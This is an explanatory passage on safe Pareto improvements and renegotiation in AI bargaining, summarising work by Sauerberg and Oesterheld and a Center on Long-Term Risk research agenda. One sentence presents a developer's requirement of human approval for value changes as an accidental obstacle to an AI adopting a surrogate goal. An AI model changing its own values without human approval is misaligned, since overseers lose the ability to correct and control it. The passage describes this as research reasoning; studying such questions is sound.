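Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study players who can credibly reveal what they would have done by default and jointly commit to do something else. In that case, a safe Pareto improvement exists whenever the game still has an inefficient outcome after removing every action that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do. Renegotiation programs are one way to make such a commitment.

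### Keeping renegotiation possible

DiGiovanni's agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk treats the incentives for renegotiation as an open question. He expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks the systems or their developers could rule these improvements out by accident. A system might commit to an unconditional demand before anyone has thought about renegotiation. A developer might forbid a system to change its values without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human is available.

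The agenda proposes testing whether current models recommend such commitments, and doing theoretical work on the assumptions about punishment, timing and transparency. A later post, summarised on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, discusses why a player might still expect to do better by opting out. It considers the incentive to make higher demands, the difficulty of agreeing on an improvement, and signals of aggressiveness. A player who refuses a safety net may look more determined, and could hope that the other side will give way.
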